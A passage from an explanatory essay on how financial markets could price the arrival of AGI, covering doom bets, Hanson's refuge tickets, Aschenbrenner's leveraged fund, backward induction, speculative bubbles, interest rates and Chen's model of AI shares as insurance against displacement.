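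The sceptic also has to consider whether the pessimist will pay. Grilo calculated that the money would have to grow by 20% over the period to do as much good as donating it immediately. Since the bet doubles the money, he needed to expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment.

Security would protect the sceptic, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet for the pessimist. Someone with €20,000 in the bank who receives €10,000 and must leave the €20,000 untouched until 2028 can spend less before the end than they could without the bet. The bet helps a pessimist whose wealth is hard to spend, such as a house or future earnings, or one whom the sceptic trusts without security. This may be one reason the known bets are small. A large market in them would be much like the bond market, where a high chance of an end should already raise interest rates.

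### Refuge tickets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed an asset that would keep its value until as close to the end as possible. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine, stocked with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers would live there, along with ten people who could run the equipment and thirty amateurs. The refuge would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its owner an amateur's place for a set period. People could trade tickets years in advance, so someone who expected a catastrophe could buy early and sell at a profit once others became worried.

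Ticket prices would also change with interest rates and general wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore suggests building a plain hotel near each refuge, with similar comforts but little protection. The number of hotel tickets people would trade for one refuge ticket would then measure how worried they were. Some tickets could be valid only if a government adopted a certain policy, such as a programme to cool the climate. Their prices would show whether traders thought the policy made disaster more likely. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could hold 36 people for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

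The comparison works for disasters that people in the refuge would survive. Suppose a place in either building is worth $100 in ordinary times. In a disaster, a place in the refuge is worth $50,000 in today's money and a place in the hotel is worth nothing. With a 1% chance of such a disaster, a refuge ticket costs $599 and a hotel ticket $99, a ratio of about 6. If there is also a 20% chance that everyone dies, including the people in the refuge, the prices fall to $479 and $79, but the ratio is still about 6.

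Andrews and Farboodi proved this cancellation for any two claims that pay on the same date. We might therefore learn something from refuge tickets about pandemics or nuclear war, but much less about a superintelligent AI that could find and kill the people in the mine. We would learn nothing about unlimited plenty, since nobody would need a refuge in that case.

One of Hanson's readers thought that people in power would confiscate the tickets in a crisis. Hanson later argued that prices would still be useful if ticket owners had a substantial chance of getting in and that chance did not depend much on the policy in question.

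### Why everyone cannot sell

Somebody has to own every share, so a company's shareholders cannot all get rid of their shares by selling. If they all want to sell at today's price and nobody wants to buy, the price falls until people are willing to hold all the shares.

Suppose everyone is like the first owner in the example and expects to be 50 times richer under AGI. At $10 they would all like to sell, but they would find no buyers. Once the price falls to about 90 cents, they are content to keep what they have. The market still sets a price, though it is 92% below the expected payoff, and that price would fall to 52 cents if they came to think AGI had a 50% chance.

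If other kinds of investor exist, the price also depends on how much money they have. Suppose people like the first owner hold all 100 of a company's shares, and people who give to charity have $500 between them and cannot borrow. At any price between 90 cents and $10.90, the owners want to sell all their shares and the givers want to spend all their money. The 100 shares therefore sell for $500, or $5 each. If the givers had $800, the price would be $8. More money would keep raising the price until it reached $10.90, which is all a share is worth to the givers.

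In this example the buyers are paying for the chance of AGI, which the commenter thought nobody would do. But an observer could easily assume that the $5 price equals the expected payoff, and so infer that investors give AGI a 4% chance, although everyone involved puts it at 10%.

If the givers could borrow, they could buy more shares and push the price closer to $10.90. But they would then have to meet their lenders' demands, and might have to sell at a bad time even if their views on AGI hadn't changed.

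### Reasons to keep the shares

Apart from the hope of selling at a higher price before the end, Maxwell's reasons for owning AI shares depend on what ownership or money could achieve.

One reason to own shares is influence. Shareholders can vote and ask questions at annual meetings, and a company's managers answer to a board that answers to the shareholders. The sceptical commenter replied that $1,000 of shares would not buy a meaningful say in a secretive AGI project, and that getting to know the programmers would work better. This seems right for a small investor. Influence is a better reason for someone with a very large stake, but only if the shares carry votes, which some of Alphabet's do not.

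Another is mission hedging, which means investing to have more money in the scenarios where a cause needs it most. A donor worried about climate change might buy oil shares, because high oil profits would probably mean more emissions and more work to do. Someone who wants to make AI safe might buy AI shares for the same reason.

The formula for the three owners shows when this makes sense. A donor who thinks a dollar would do three times as much good if AGI came should value the share at 90 cents plus $30, or $30.90. But a payment that arrives after an AI has killed everyone has a weight of zero, so the share price needs to rise while researchers still have time to spend the money.

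Some people use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. They think safety work has little chance of succeeding if AGI comes quickly, so they would rather have money if progress stalls and there is time to use it. If a donor thinks a dollar does only a fifth as much good when AGI comes early, the share is worth $2.90 to them. They should sell it at $10 and buy something that does well when AI disappoints. Mission hedging therefore supports buying AI shares only for donors who think money would still be useful in a fast transition.

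Many donors to AI safety have much of their wealth in AI companies. A crash in AI shares would cut their giving, perhaps just when the public was losing interest in AI safety. Mission hedgers can reply that the work would be less urgent if the crash meant slower progress, but shares can also crash for financial reasons while the technology keeps improving. Critics also see a conflict of interest, because a donor whose fortune depends on AI companies may be reluctant to support a pause in development.

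Wealth might also matter in a very unequal future. If AGI makes its owners enormously rich while other people lose their wages, an investor cannot be sure of being among the winners without owning some of the winning companies. Such an investor is closer to the third owner than to the first.

### What investors who expect AGI have done

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known investor to have acted on a belief in AGI. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay urging governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI might arrive (Fortune, 2025). The same year he started a hedge fund of the same name. Hedge funds are private funds that can borrow money and bet against shares as well as buy them.

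Someone who expects AGI can still think that a particular AI company's shares cost too much. Aschenbrenner's fund held $8.46 billion of bets against chipmakers at the end of March 2026 and had increased its bets on computing and memory companies, according to Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's 'Situational Awareness' Files 13F Quarterly Investment Disclosure* (2026).

The fund grew to $45 billion, partly with borrowed money. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. A fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own can buy four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall in their price wipes out its own money. In July 2026 traders began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and memory shares fell by about 30%.

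Other traders had worked out what the fund owned and sold the same shares short, betting that Aschenbrenner would have to sell. As prices fell, banks demanded more collateral for their loans, and he sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Aschenbrenner compared the process to a bank run in a letter to investors that Sen and Saini (2026) of Reuters saw. He also wrote that he was still very optimistic about the portfolio.

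The investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public shares at more than 10% below their market value, according to Roytburg. The fund lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports a 439% return for the first half of the year and notes that the market recovered just after the sale. In this case a believer sold at a price low enough to attract a buyer, but he did so to repay his lenders, not because he expected money to become worthless.

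Aschenbrenner kept the fund's stake in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He had tried to sell $3.5 billion of it during the crisis, but the deal fell through. When the fund returned to public markets in September, he bought AI shares again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026) reports that on 30 September the fund held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, and smaller stakes in several other companies. The fund also held call options, which give the right to buy shares at a set price, on companies including the memory maker Sandisk.

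SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. The filing covers only one day, so the fund may have sold before the fall. By late November, about 70% of its portfolio was in public shares and 30% in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). Aschenbrenner had told investors that he might reduce the stake in Anthropic, which had by then gone public, although he still considered it good value at the offering price.

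This record contradicts the claim that anyone who expects AGI will want to sell AI shares. It is weaker evidence that investors value payoffs after AGI, because companies that sell memory chips and computing power can make large profits while others are still trying to build AGI, and an investor can sell those companies' shares before AGI arrives. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reported that Aschenbrenner was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and to trade with borrowed money again.

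## Shares that pay only after the end

Aschenbrenner could profit from chipmakers because they earn money while laboratories are still trying to build AGI. The objection is much stronger against an asset that pays nothing useful until AGI has arrived. The 2023 reply to Chow and colleagues, posted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, describes such an asset and concludes that nobody should pay anything for it.

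### The money machine

Suppose a machine takes in $1 and later pays out $100, plus enough interest to make up for the wait. If everyone knows that it will pay, the machine is worth $99 today, even to an owner who needs cash tomorrow, because a patient investor will buy it for that much. Distant payoffs normally affect today's prices in this way.

Now suppose the machine will pay $100 one day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone will be either dead or too rich to want the money. In the simplest case, everyone knows that AI will arrive on a Friday, so the machine will pay on Saturday.

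1. Whoever owns the machine on Friday night will receive $100 that is no use to them. Nobody will pay for the machine on Friday.
2. Someone who buys it on Thursday can gain only by selling it on Friday. Since nobody will buy it then, nobody will pay for it on Thursday either.
3. The same reasoning applies to Wednesday, to Tuesday and to every earlier day, so the machine is worth nothing today.

Economists call this backward induction, which means working out today's price by starting at the last date and reasoning back one step at a time. According to the reply, anyone who pays for the machine is relying on a "greater fool", a later buyer who makes a worse mistake.

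The argument is harder to make if nobody knows when AI will arrive, because there is no known last day to reason back from. A person who buys the machine today will lose everything if AI arrives tomorrow, and otherwise can sell it at tomorrow's price. A price that is always zero is consistent with this, but so is a price that rises fast enough to make up for the risk. If investors discount the future at 5% a year and the hazard rate for AI's arrival is 10% a year, the price has to rise by about 16% a year until AI arrives. A machine that sells for $1 today would then sell for $90 in 30 years and about $1,800 in 50 years if AI still had not arrived.

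The usual reason for rejecting such a price is that buyers would run out of money. Suppose a company that pays only after the end is worth $1 billion today, and the world's wealth is $500 trillion and grows by 3% a year. After about 109 years without AI, the company would be worth more than everything people own, so nobody could buy all of it at that price. Investors can work this out in advance, so the backward induction can start from that point.

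With a 10% hazard, the chance of going 109 years without AI is less than 1 in 50,000. The argument for a zero price holds however small that chance is, but only if today's traders take account of a sale that will almost certainly never happen and trust all later traders to do the same. This makes the argument much less convincing as a description of real traders when the date is unknown.

### An early share and a late share

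Most companies are quite different from the machine, which is an extreme case. We can compare two shares, again with a discount rate of 5% and a hazard rate of 10%. The early share pays $4 a year until the end and nothing afterwards. The late share pays nothing until the end and then pays $100 once.

With no danger of an end, the early share is worth $4 ÷ 5% = $80. The hazard raises the discount rate by 10 percentage points, so the share is worth $4 ÷ 15%, or about $27. It loses two-thirds of its value but remains a good investment. The late share is worth nothing if everyone is sure that its $100 will be useless.

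If shareholders might still have a use for the money after the end, the late share also has value today. At a hazard of 10% a year, the end comes after ten years on average, and a dollar paid when it comes is worth about 67 cents today. If the $100 has a 10% chance of being as useful then as it would be now, the late share is worth $6.67.

| Yearly hazard | Early share | Late share if the payment is certainly useless | Late share if there is a 10% chance that it is useful |
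|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $80.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $40.00 | $0 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $26.67 | $0 | $6.67 |
| 20% | $16.00 | $0 | $8.00 |

Investors who come to expect the end sooner will pay less for the early share. They will pay more for the late share, but only if they think its payment might be useful. The late share's price therefore depends largely on whether property rights would survive AGI and whether money would still buy anything people want. One commenter on the reply thought that people with a trillion dollars each might still compete for a galaxy of their own. Even a small chance that the payment will be useful can raise the price if the payment is very large.

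Actual AI companies are a mixture of the two. One that will earn most of its profits by selling software to offices over the next ten years is mainly an early share, and backward induction leaves most of its value intact. A laboratory that loses money every year and expects to make its fortune from superintelligence is closer to a late share. It may still be worth a lot to someone who expects AGI to transform the economy slowly, because the laboratory could then earn profits for years before money stopped mattering.

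### What the induction assumes

Backward induction gives a price of zero only if every investor is certain that the payoff will be useless. Each must also know that the others are certain, since otherwise someone might hold the machine in the hope of selling it to someone who doubts this.

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, studied traders who do agree in this way. In his model, a fixed number of traders start with the same beliefs, although each may later receive private information. They consider the whole future instead of comparing today's price only with tomorrow's. Tirole proved that none of these traders will pay more for a share than its expected dividends are worth, whether or not they can sell short.

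His proof relies on the fact that people profit from a bubble only by getting out of it. A trader who buys an overpriced share must plan to sell it and leave the market at some point. But if the number of traders is finite, they cannot all leave, because the last one would have nobody to sell to. Traders who understand this will not buy in the first place.

Different information alone also gives people with the same starting beliefs little reason to bet against each other. Tirole gives the example of a speaker who states a proposition at a seminar and offers to bet that it is true. Listeners who know nothing about it will not bet against an expert. Anyone who does accept probably has a counterexample in mind, so the speaker should withdraw the offer. An investor who is offered a cheap late share should be suspicious for the same reason.

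Tirole lists several conditions under which people may trade after all. They may enjoy risk, start with different beliefs, or want insurance against some other loss. Some may also be irrational, or have to buy or sell whatever the price. Different starting beliefs are the most obvious exception for AGI, since well-informed people have read the same arguments about it for years and still disagree.

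### Selling to people who disagree

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely about advanced AI, raised this objection in the comments on the reply. He pointed out that people who foresaw progress in AI had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI. Each advance led other investors to expect larger sales, so share prices rose long before anyone had built AGI. Shulman argued that prices can rise this way even if AGI will eventually kill every shareholder or take their property, as long as enough investors think ownership might continue to matter.

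He also gave a reason why it might. A group of governments that wanted to build AGI quickly and safely would need computing power and skilled people, so it would have an incentive to make believable promises that those who provided them would be rewarded afterwards.

The reply's author agreed with most of this. He had only meant to show that interest rates are poor evidence about AGI. He had accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would bring either extinction or riches for everyone, but he did not think those were the only possibilities. So the two disagreed less about AI shares than the machine argument suggests.

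An investor can profit from a payoff they consider worthless if other people will later pay for it. Suppose someone is sure that the machine's $100 will be useless, but thinks there is a 50% chance that an impressive new AI system will lead other people to think next year that it might be useful. Those people would then pay $30 for the machine. If AI cannot arrive within the year and we ignore impatience, the sceptic should be willing to pay up to $15 today. The later buyers would be acting reasonably given their beliefs, since they would think the payment had at least a 30% chance of being as useful as $100 is now.

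Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed how far this can raise a price. They say investors speculate when the right to resell a share makes them willing to pay more for it than if they had to keep it forever. In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each period, and a dollar next period is worth 75 cents now. Two groups of investors see the same dividends but draw different conclusions from them. After a period with no dividend, the first group puts the chance of a dividend next period at 1/2 and the second at 1/3. After a dividend, the first group puts the chance of another at 1/3 and the second at 3/4.

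| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the first group if they must keep the share | $1.33 | $1.22 |
| Value to the second group if they must keep the share | $1.45 | $1.91 |
| Market price | $1.85 | $2.08 |

The second group always values the dividends more highly. If it always held the share, the price would be $1.45 after a period with no dividend and $1.91 after a dividend. The first group could then buy at $1.45, wait for a dividend and sell to the second group at $1.91. Its members think this plan is worth $1.75, so they bid the price up to $1.75. The second group, knowing that it can sell for $1.75 when dividends stop, will now pay $2.03 after a dividend. The groups keep raising each other's bids until the prices reach $1.85 and $2.08, which is more than anyone would pay to keep the share.

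The extra value that comes from disagreement does not depend on the market lasting forever. Harrison and Kreps distinguish it from a pure bubble, in which the price keeps rising only because people expect it to. If everyone knows dividends will stop on a certain date, a pure bubble is impossible, but the extra value can remain until shortly before then. An early share in an AI company could therefore sell for more than any investor thinks its dividends are worth, even if all investors agreed on when the economy would end.

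A late share can have a price above zero only if at least some investors think its payment might be useful, or expect other investors to think so later. Disagreement about when AGI will come is not enough, because if both groups are certain that money will be useless after that, neither values the payment and the price is still zero.

### Why short selling matters

Harrison and Kreps assume that nobody can sell the share short, and they call this assumption crucial. Without it, investors who thought the price too high could sell short. The optimists would then have to hold more shares than the company had issued, and the price would fall. Short selling would stop only when each side had bet so much that it was afraid to bet more.

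The late share would be especially attractive to sell short. Suppose optimists will pay $20 for it. Someone certain that money will be useless after AGI could sell it short, spend the $20, and expect to owe $100 only when money is useless. They would see the sale as free money and want to sell as many shares as the optimists could afford. Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan works in a similar way.

In practice, short sellers have to provide collateral and add to it if the price rises. A short seller who must leave the $20 with a broker until AGI arrives can't spend it. If news about AI makes optimists willing to pay $40, the broker will ask for more money, and the short seller may have to buy the share back at a loss even if they are right that it will be worthless. These rules discourage people who think late shares are worthless from trading, so the price mostly reflects the views of people who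 think the shares might be worth something.

### A bubble that everyone expects to burst

Investors who agree about everything may also pay more for a share than its dividends are worth. *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) describes an economy in which a new technology such as AI leads to a boom. Everyone knows that the boom will end and that share prices will then fall to the value of the dividends. If they also know the date, backward induction rules out a bubble from the start. If the date is random, there can be a bubble, and under certain conditions there has to be one.

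Their simplest model contains only young and old people. The young earn an income, spend part of it and use the rest to buy shares from the old. The old spend all their dividends and the money from selling their shares. The young always save the same fraction of their income, so the total value of shares rises in line with incomes. If incomes quadruple while dividends only double, the ratio of share prices to dividends doubles.

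To find the bubble, we can divide today's price into three parts. The first pays for next period's dividend, the second for what the share will be worth if the boom ends next period, and the third for what it will be worth if the boom continues. We can divide the third part in the same way for the following period, and so on. The bubble is whatever is left of the third part after repeating this forever.

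If the dividend and the end of the boom are together worth 20% as much as the remainder in every period, only about a hundredth of 1% of the price is left after 50 periods, and eventually nothing is. If that figure halves each period, from 20% to 10% to 5% and so on, about 69% of the price is left however long the boom continues. So Hirano and colleagues find that a bubble needs two conditions:

- While the boom lasts, incomes must outgrow dividends, so that dividends become tiny compared with share prices.
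- The value that investors put on the share in case the boom ends must also become tiny compared with its value in case the boom continues.

The second condition involves risk aversion. The longer the boom lasts, the further prices will fall when it ends. The old live on what they get from their shares, so a bigger fall will leave them poorer and make each dollar more useful to them. The table shows what happens if a share pays its owner only a hundredth as much when the boom ends as when it continues, leaving out the probabilities of the two outcomes.

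| γ | Weight on a dollar if the boom ends, compared with if it continues | Value of the share if the boom ends, compared with if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

When γ is below 1, the fall in the payoff matters more than the rise in the usefulness of a dollar. A bigger crash then reduces the part of today's price that comes from the share's value after a crash, which makes a bubble possible. When γ is 1 the two effects cancel, and when γ is above 1 the rise in usefulness matters more. In both cases, too much of the price comes from the share's value after a crash for a bubble to survive.

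The chance that the boom ends in any given period affects how long a bubble is likely to last, but not whether there is one. It multiplies the amounts in the second condition by a constant, which cannot prevent them from shrinking. With a 10% chance of ending in each period, the boom lasts ten periods on average, and with a 50% chance it lasts two.

The full model adds companies and research. At first, new knowledge does more for skilled work than for routine work, as when AI helps programmers and researchers before it helps other people. The boom ends once new knowledge benefits both kinds of work equally. During the boom, founders of new companies can sell shares at inflated prices, which draws skilled workers into research. A boom that ends later causes a bigger crash, but it leaves more knowledge behind, and people earn more afterwards than if it had ended sooner.

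Each buyer in this model expects a fair return without counting on selling to a greater fool, because the gains while the boom lasts make up for the risk of a crash. Tirole's proof does not apply, because new savers keep arriving. Hirano and colleagues get the same result when people live forever, as long as new people keep entering the market and buying shares from those already there. Their result does not require a limit on short selling.

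In the model, investors can rationally buy AI shares that they expect to collapse. Prices can rise far faster than dividends without anyone expecting the dividends to catch up, so high share prices may not mean that investors expect high dividends. But the condition on risk aversion is demanding. Chow and colleagues followed the economic literature in setting γ to 1 for their interest-rate calculations, and at that value the bubble disappears.

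The economy continues after the boom ends, with companies still paying dividends and people still needing money. If the boom ended in extinction or unlimited plenty instead, investors would give no weight to a dollar received then, so the share's value at that point would add nothing to its price today. The second condition would no longer be an obstacle, even with γ at 1, and a bubble would only require incomes to outgrow dividends fast enough.

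A late share pays no dividends before the end. If people are certain that its payment will be useless, any price they would pay for it is a bubble. In this respect it resembles a banknote, which people accept because they expect others to accept it later. Philippe Weil modelled assets of this kind in 1987, and Hirano and colleagues compare their model with his. Weil's bubble, unlike theirs, can exist only if its chance of surviving each period is high enough. If people care equally about youth and old age, and earn three times as much when young as when old, that chance must be more than one in three.

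If a period in Weil's model is 30 years, a 10% yearly hazard leaves a 5% chance of surviving it, so the late share must be worth zero. With a hazard below about 3.7% a year, the share could have a positive price even though everyone knew it would never pay anything useful. In this model, the reply's conclusion about the money machine holds if the end is likely to come soon, but not necessarily if it is a long way off.

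### Interest rates as a poll of savers

The reply used the machine to argue that interest rates are weak evidence about AGI. Chow and colleagues had estimated that if long-term rates were 3 percentage points too low, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds alone. They doubted that professional traders would leave so much money unclaimed. The reply countered that traders could collect it only if rates rose early enough for them to spend it. It compared the trade to knowing that a racetrack will burn down tomorrow and betting at the track that few people will place bets there in two days, when nobody would be there to pay you for being right.

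A well-informed investor could still save less and spend more. But the reply's author estimated the world's assets at $500 trillion or more, and even a billionaire can spend only a tiny fraction of that. He thought tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before interest rates moved. He concluded that rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe, not those of the best-informed investors.

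A simple calculation supports him on the size of the effect. Suppose that γ is 1, impatience is 2% a year and consumption grows by 2% a year, so that the safe rate is 4%. Each year, people in this economy spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their impatience plus the hazard they expect, which is 2% for someone who expects no end and 12% for someone who expects a 10% hazard. If the believers own 1% of all wealth, they account for almost 6% of spending, and the safe rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points. The effect then fades as they use up their money. But if total wealth is $500 trillion, 1% of it is $5 trillion, and a believer with $50 billion would raise the rate by less than a hundredth of a point.

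Defenders of the interest-rate argument answered that prices can move without any trading. If everyone reads the same news and becomes equally worried about an end, owners will accept less for their bonds and buyers will offer less. In the earlier example, a 4% hazard cut the price of $1 due in ten years from 55 to 37 cents without anyone having to sell. This is a good answer to the claim that people must spend enormous sums before prices can move, but it does not show that a few experts can move the price. It assumes that almost everyone has come to share their view, which is what "a poll" meant in the reply.

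Sometimes, though, a small number of informed people do seem to move prices. Chow and colleagues describe how the economist Armen Alchian used share prices in the 1950s to work out which metal the American government had used in its hydrogen bomb tests. Nobody had told the public that it was lithium, but the shares of lithium producers rose by 461% after the tests were announced, while those of companies producing other candidate metals barely moved. Alchian's employer, the RAND Corporation, suppressed his paper.

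Traders who knew about the lithium could enjoy their profits and reinvest them, and other people had good reason to copy their trades. None of this happens if the profit arrives with the end of the world. Other traders may also have inferred from the buying of lithium shares that somebody knew a secret, much as the speaker at Tirole's seminar would learn from a listener who accepted the bet. Most arguments about AGI are public, however, so if a famous AI researcher sells government bonds, other investors may simply conclude that the researcher has unusual opinions.

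One participant in the debate applied this to shares. Even if investors with $1 trillion expected AGI soon and put it all into chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers, they could buy only a small part of those industries at current prices. If they drove prices much higher, a larger group of other investors would sell to them, which would limit the rise. He had seen something similar after the American election of 2020. He and others profited by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result, but Trump's supporters had staked so much money that the odds stayed wrong. Another participant objected that some betting sites limit how much each person can stake, whereas the market for government bonds is enormous and open to professionals. He replied that the odds had also been wrong on cryptocurrency betting markets without such limits.

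A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, observed that investment firms pay analysts to find underpriced shares, but not to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide whether to spend their savings. The commenter therefore expected share prices to be accurate relative to each other, but saw no reason to expect the same of interest rates.

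Another commenter used backward induction to argue against the reply. Suppose everyone knows that savers will panic one day before AI arrives, making bond prices fall. Traders should then sell bonds two days before AI arrives, but this would make prices fall that day, so they should sell three days before, and so on back to the present. Similarly, shop prices may start to rise as soon as a government promises to print a lot of money next month. The reply's author thought that this would work only if traders still wanted the profits. That answer is fair if savers notice the danger on the last day, when there is hardly any time to spend the money, but much weaker if they notice five years ahead, because a trader who acts before them then has at least five years to enjoy the gain.

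Anyone who bets on higher interest rates is therefore betting on when ordinary savers will change their minds and how they will then act. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more instead of less. In Maresca's model, according to the abstract quoted on Marginal Revolution, transformative AI slightly lowers bond yields at every maturity, even if companies adopt it very quickly.

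## AI shares as insurance against losing from AI

Shares in AI companies should pay the most if AI succeeds, which is when a worker who has lost wages to AI needs the money. A bond pays the same whether or not the worker loses the job. So the owner in the earlier example who expected to become a quarter poorer valued AI shares as insurance against that loss.

Economists call this danger "displacement," a fall in the share of income going to existing workers and investors when new technology enriches others. If enough investors fear it, AI shares can be expensive even though their buyers would rather AGI never came. The argument applies only to futures in which people still need money.

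### A household that AI leaves behind

Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, models this fear in *Hedging the Singularity*. In the model, a typical household earns wages and owns public shares, and its willingness to buy those shares determines their prices. A second group, the AI owners, holds founders' stakes and other private shares in AI companies, which the household cannot buy.

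Each year there is a small chance of a singularity, which in this model is a sudden jump in AI productivity. It may kill everyone. If it doesn't, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share of it halves. Public AI companies also then pay a larger share of all dividends. The table shows the baseline numbers for a household that starts with 70% of consumption, leaving out that year's ordinary growth.

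| | Before | After a singularity that people survive |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 100 | 150 |
| Household's share of it | 70% | 35% |
| Household's consumption | 70 | 52.5 |
| AI companies' share of dividends | 15% | 32% |
| Dividends of AI companies | 15 | 48 |
| Dividends of other companies | 85 | 102 |

After a singularity, the economy is 50% larger, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Chen sets γ at 4, so an extra dollar is worth (3/4)^−4, or 3.16, times as much to the household as before. The dividends of AI companies grow to 3.2 times their earlier size, and those of other companies to 1.2 times. Another singularity may follow in any later year and halve the household's share again.

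The household values shares by Cochrane's equation. If the price-dividend ratio is the same next year as this year, it equals A ÷ (1 − A), where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − π) + π(1 − ξ) × w × G]

Here π is the yearly chance of a singularity, and ξ is the chance that a singularity kills everyone. The weight w is 3.16, as above, and G is the factor by which the singularity multiplies the company's dividends. Chen sets β at 0.96 and ordinary growth, g, at 2%, which makes the part before the brackets 0.905. The price is finite only if A is below 1.

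With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no danger of extinction, A for other companies is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2), or 0.930, and the ratio is 13.3. The same formula gives about 76 for AI companies, which is far too high. It assumes that every later singularity will more than double their share of dividends, as the first one does, but a 32% share can't double twice. The paper therefore calculates the ratios for AI shares numerically, one singularity after another. Each cell below gives the ratio for AI shares, the ratio for other shares and, in brackets, the first divided by the second.

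| Yearly chance of a singularity | No extinction | 5% of singularities cause extinction | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 / 9.8 (1.1) | 10.4 / 9.8 (1.1) | 10.3 / 9.7 (1.1) | 10.2 / 9.7 (1.1) |
| 0.2% | 11.5 / 10.1 (1.1) | 11.4 / 10.0 (1.1) | 11.3 / 10.0 (1.1) | 11.0 / 9.9 (1.1) |
| 0.5% | 15.5 / 11.1 (1.4) | 15.0 / 11.0 (1.4) | 14.6 / 10.8 (1.3) | 13.8 / 10.6 (1.3) |
| 0.8% | 21.2 / 12.3 (1.7) | 20.2 / 12.1 (1.7) | 19.2 / 11.8 (1.6) | 17.4 / 11.4 (1.5) |
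| 1.0% | 26.5 / 13.3 (2.0) | 24.8 / 12.9 (1.9) | 23.2 / 12.6 (1.8) | 20.5 / 12.0 (1.7) |

With no chance of a singularity, every share would sell for 9.5 times its dividend. A 1% chance nearly triples the price of AI shares. It also raises the price of other shares by 40%, because their dividends grow a little just when the household becomes poorer.

### What the insurance costs

A high price for insurance means a low return for whoever buys it. In the 1% case without extinction, the model implies that AI shares return about 6% in a year with no singularity, compared with about 10% for other shares. If a singularity comes, money invested in AI shares grows to two and a half times its value the year before. Singularities are too rare to make up the difference, so the average return on AI shares is about 7%, less than the 10% on a safe bond. The household holds them anyway, as people hold fire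 insurance. An investor who isn't afraid of losing their income would do better with bonds.

The risk of extinction makes AI shares less useful as insurance. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5, while that of other shares falls only from 13.3 to 12.0. AI shares lose more because more of their value comes from the years after a singularity. This adds only 0.2% a year to the risk of extinction. If the same added risk came from an asteroid instead, and every singularity were survivable, AI shares would still sell for about 25 times their dividends. Growing fear of AI can therefore raise the price of AI shares if investors fear losing their jobs, or lower it if they fear extinction.

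In the model, AI shares are 1.3 to 2 times as expensive as others, relative to dividends, when the yearly chance of a singularity is between 0.5% and 1%. The paper compares this with the NASDAQ Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 index since 2015. This is weak evidence that investors are buying AI shares as insurance. The paper acknowledges that the S&P 500 also contains many AI companies and that part of the NASDAQ's lead comes from faster growth in earnings. Even the model's AI shares are cheaper, relative to dividends, than actual American shares, because the model's safe interest rate is nearly 13% when there is no chance of a singularity.

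The model also sets the dividends of public companies equal to total consumption, which leaves nothing for wages or for the private companies that are supposed to enrich the AI owners. It assumes how much the household's share of consumption falls, and buying more AI shares doesn't reduce that loss. We can use the model to calculate what a household with that loss would pay for a few more shares, but not how much of the loss it could insure by buying many.

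### Companies that nobody can buy yet

The household in Chen's model can't insure itself by buying all the companies that will displace it, because much of the wealth from new technology goes to future innovators who have not yet started their companies. This idea comes from *Displacement Risk and Asset Returns*, a 2012 paper by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas. For example, nobody could have bought shares in Google in 1990, when its founders were still teenagers.

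Investors who fear such newcomers can only buy the closest available substitute. According to *Hedging the Singularity*, Gârleanu and colleagues used this to explain why growth stocks, the shares of companies that investors expect to expand quickly, earn lower returns on average than other shares. Those companies tend to do well when innovation hurts everyone else, so investors accept a lower return. In the 2012 model, new companies displace old ones continually. Chen replaces this gradual process with a sudden jump that might also kill everyone.

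Economists call markets incomplete when no traded asset covers some risk. If the household could buy the private shares too, it could keep its share of consumption, and a singularity would make it 50% richer instead of 25% poorer. A dollar would be worth a fifth as much to the household after the singularity as before, instead of three times as much. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction, AI shares would sell for 9.1 times their dividends and other shares for 8.8, so the gap between them would almost disappear.

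However, this depends on γ. With γ at 1, AI shares would still cost a third more than others even if the household were fully insured, because investors expect AI shares' dividends to grow faster. The price gap between AI shares and other shares therefore doesn't measure how much investors fear losing from AI.

A private company can also go public later. That should make it easier to insure against displacement, and so lower the premium on AI shares that were already publicly traded. But investors still can't buy shares in companies that nobody has founded yet.

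A government could provide the insurance instead. Suppose it promised to tax the AI owners' consumption at 10% after a singularity and give the money to the household, losing 5% of it to waste. The household's consumption would then fall by 12% instead of 25%. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 0.5%, and 5% of singularities cause extinction, the ratio for AI shares would drop from 15.0 to about 11.7. The ratio would drop because the household would need the companies' dividends less, even though the dividends themselves would be the same.

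### A paper written mostly by AI

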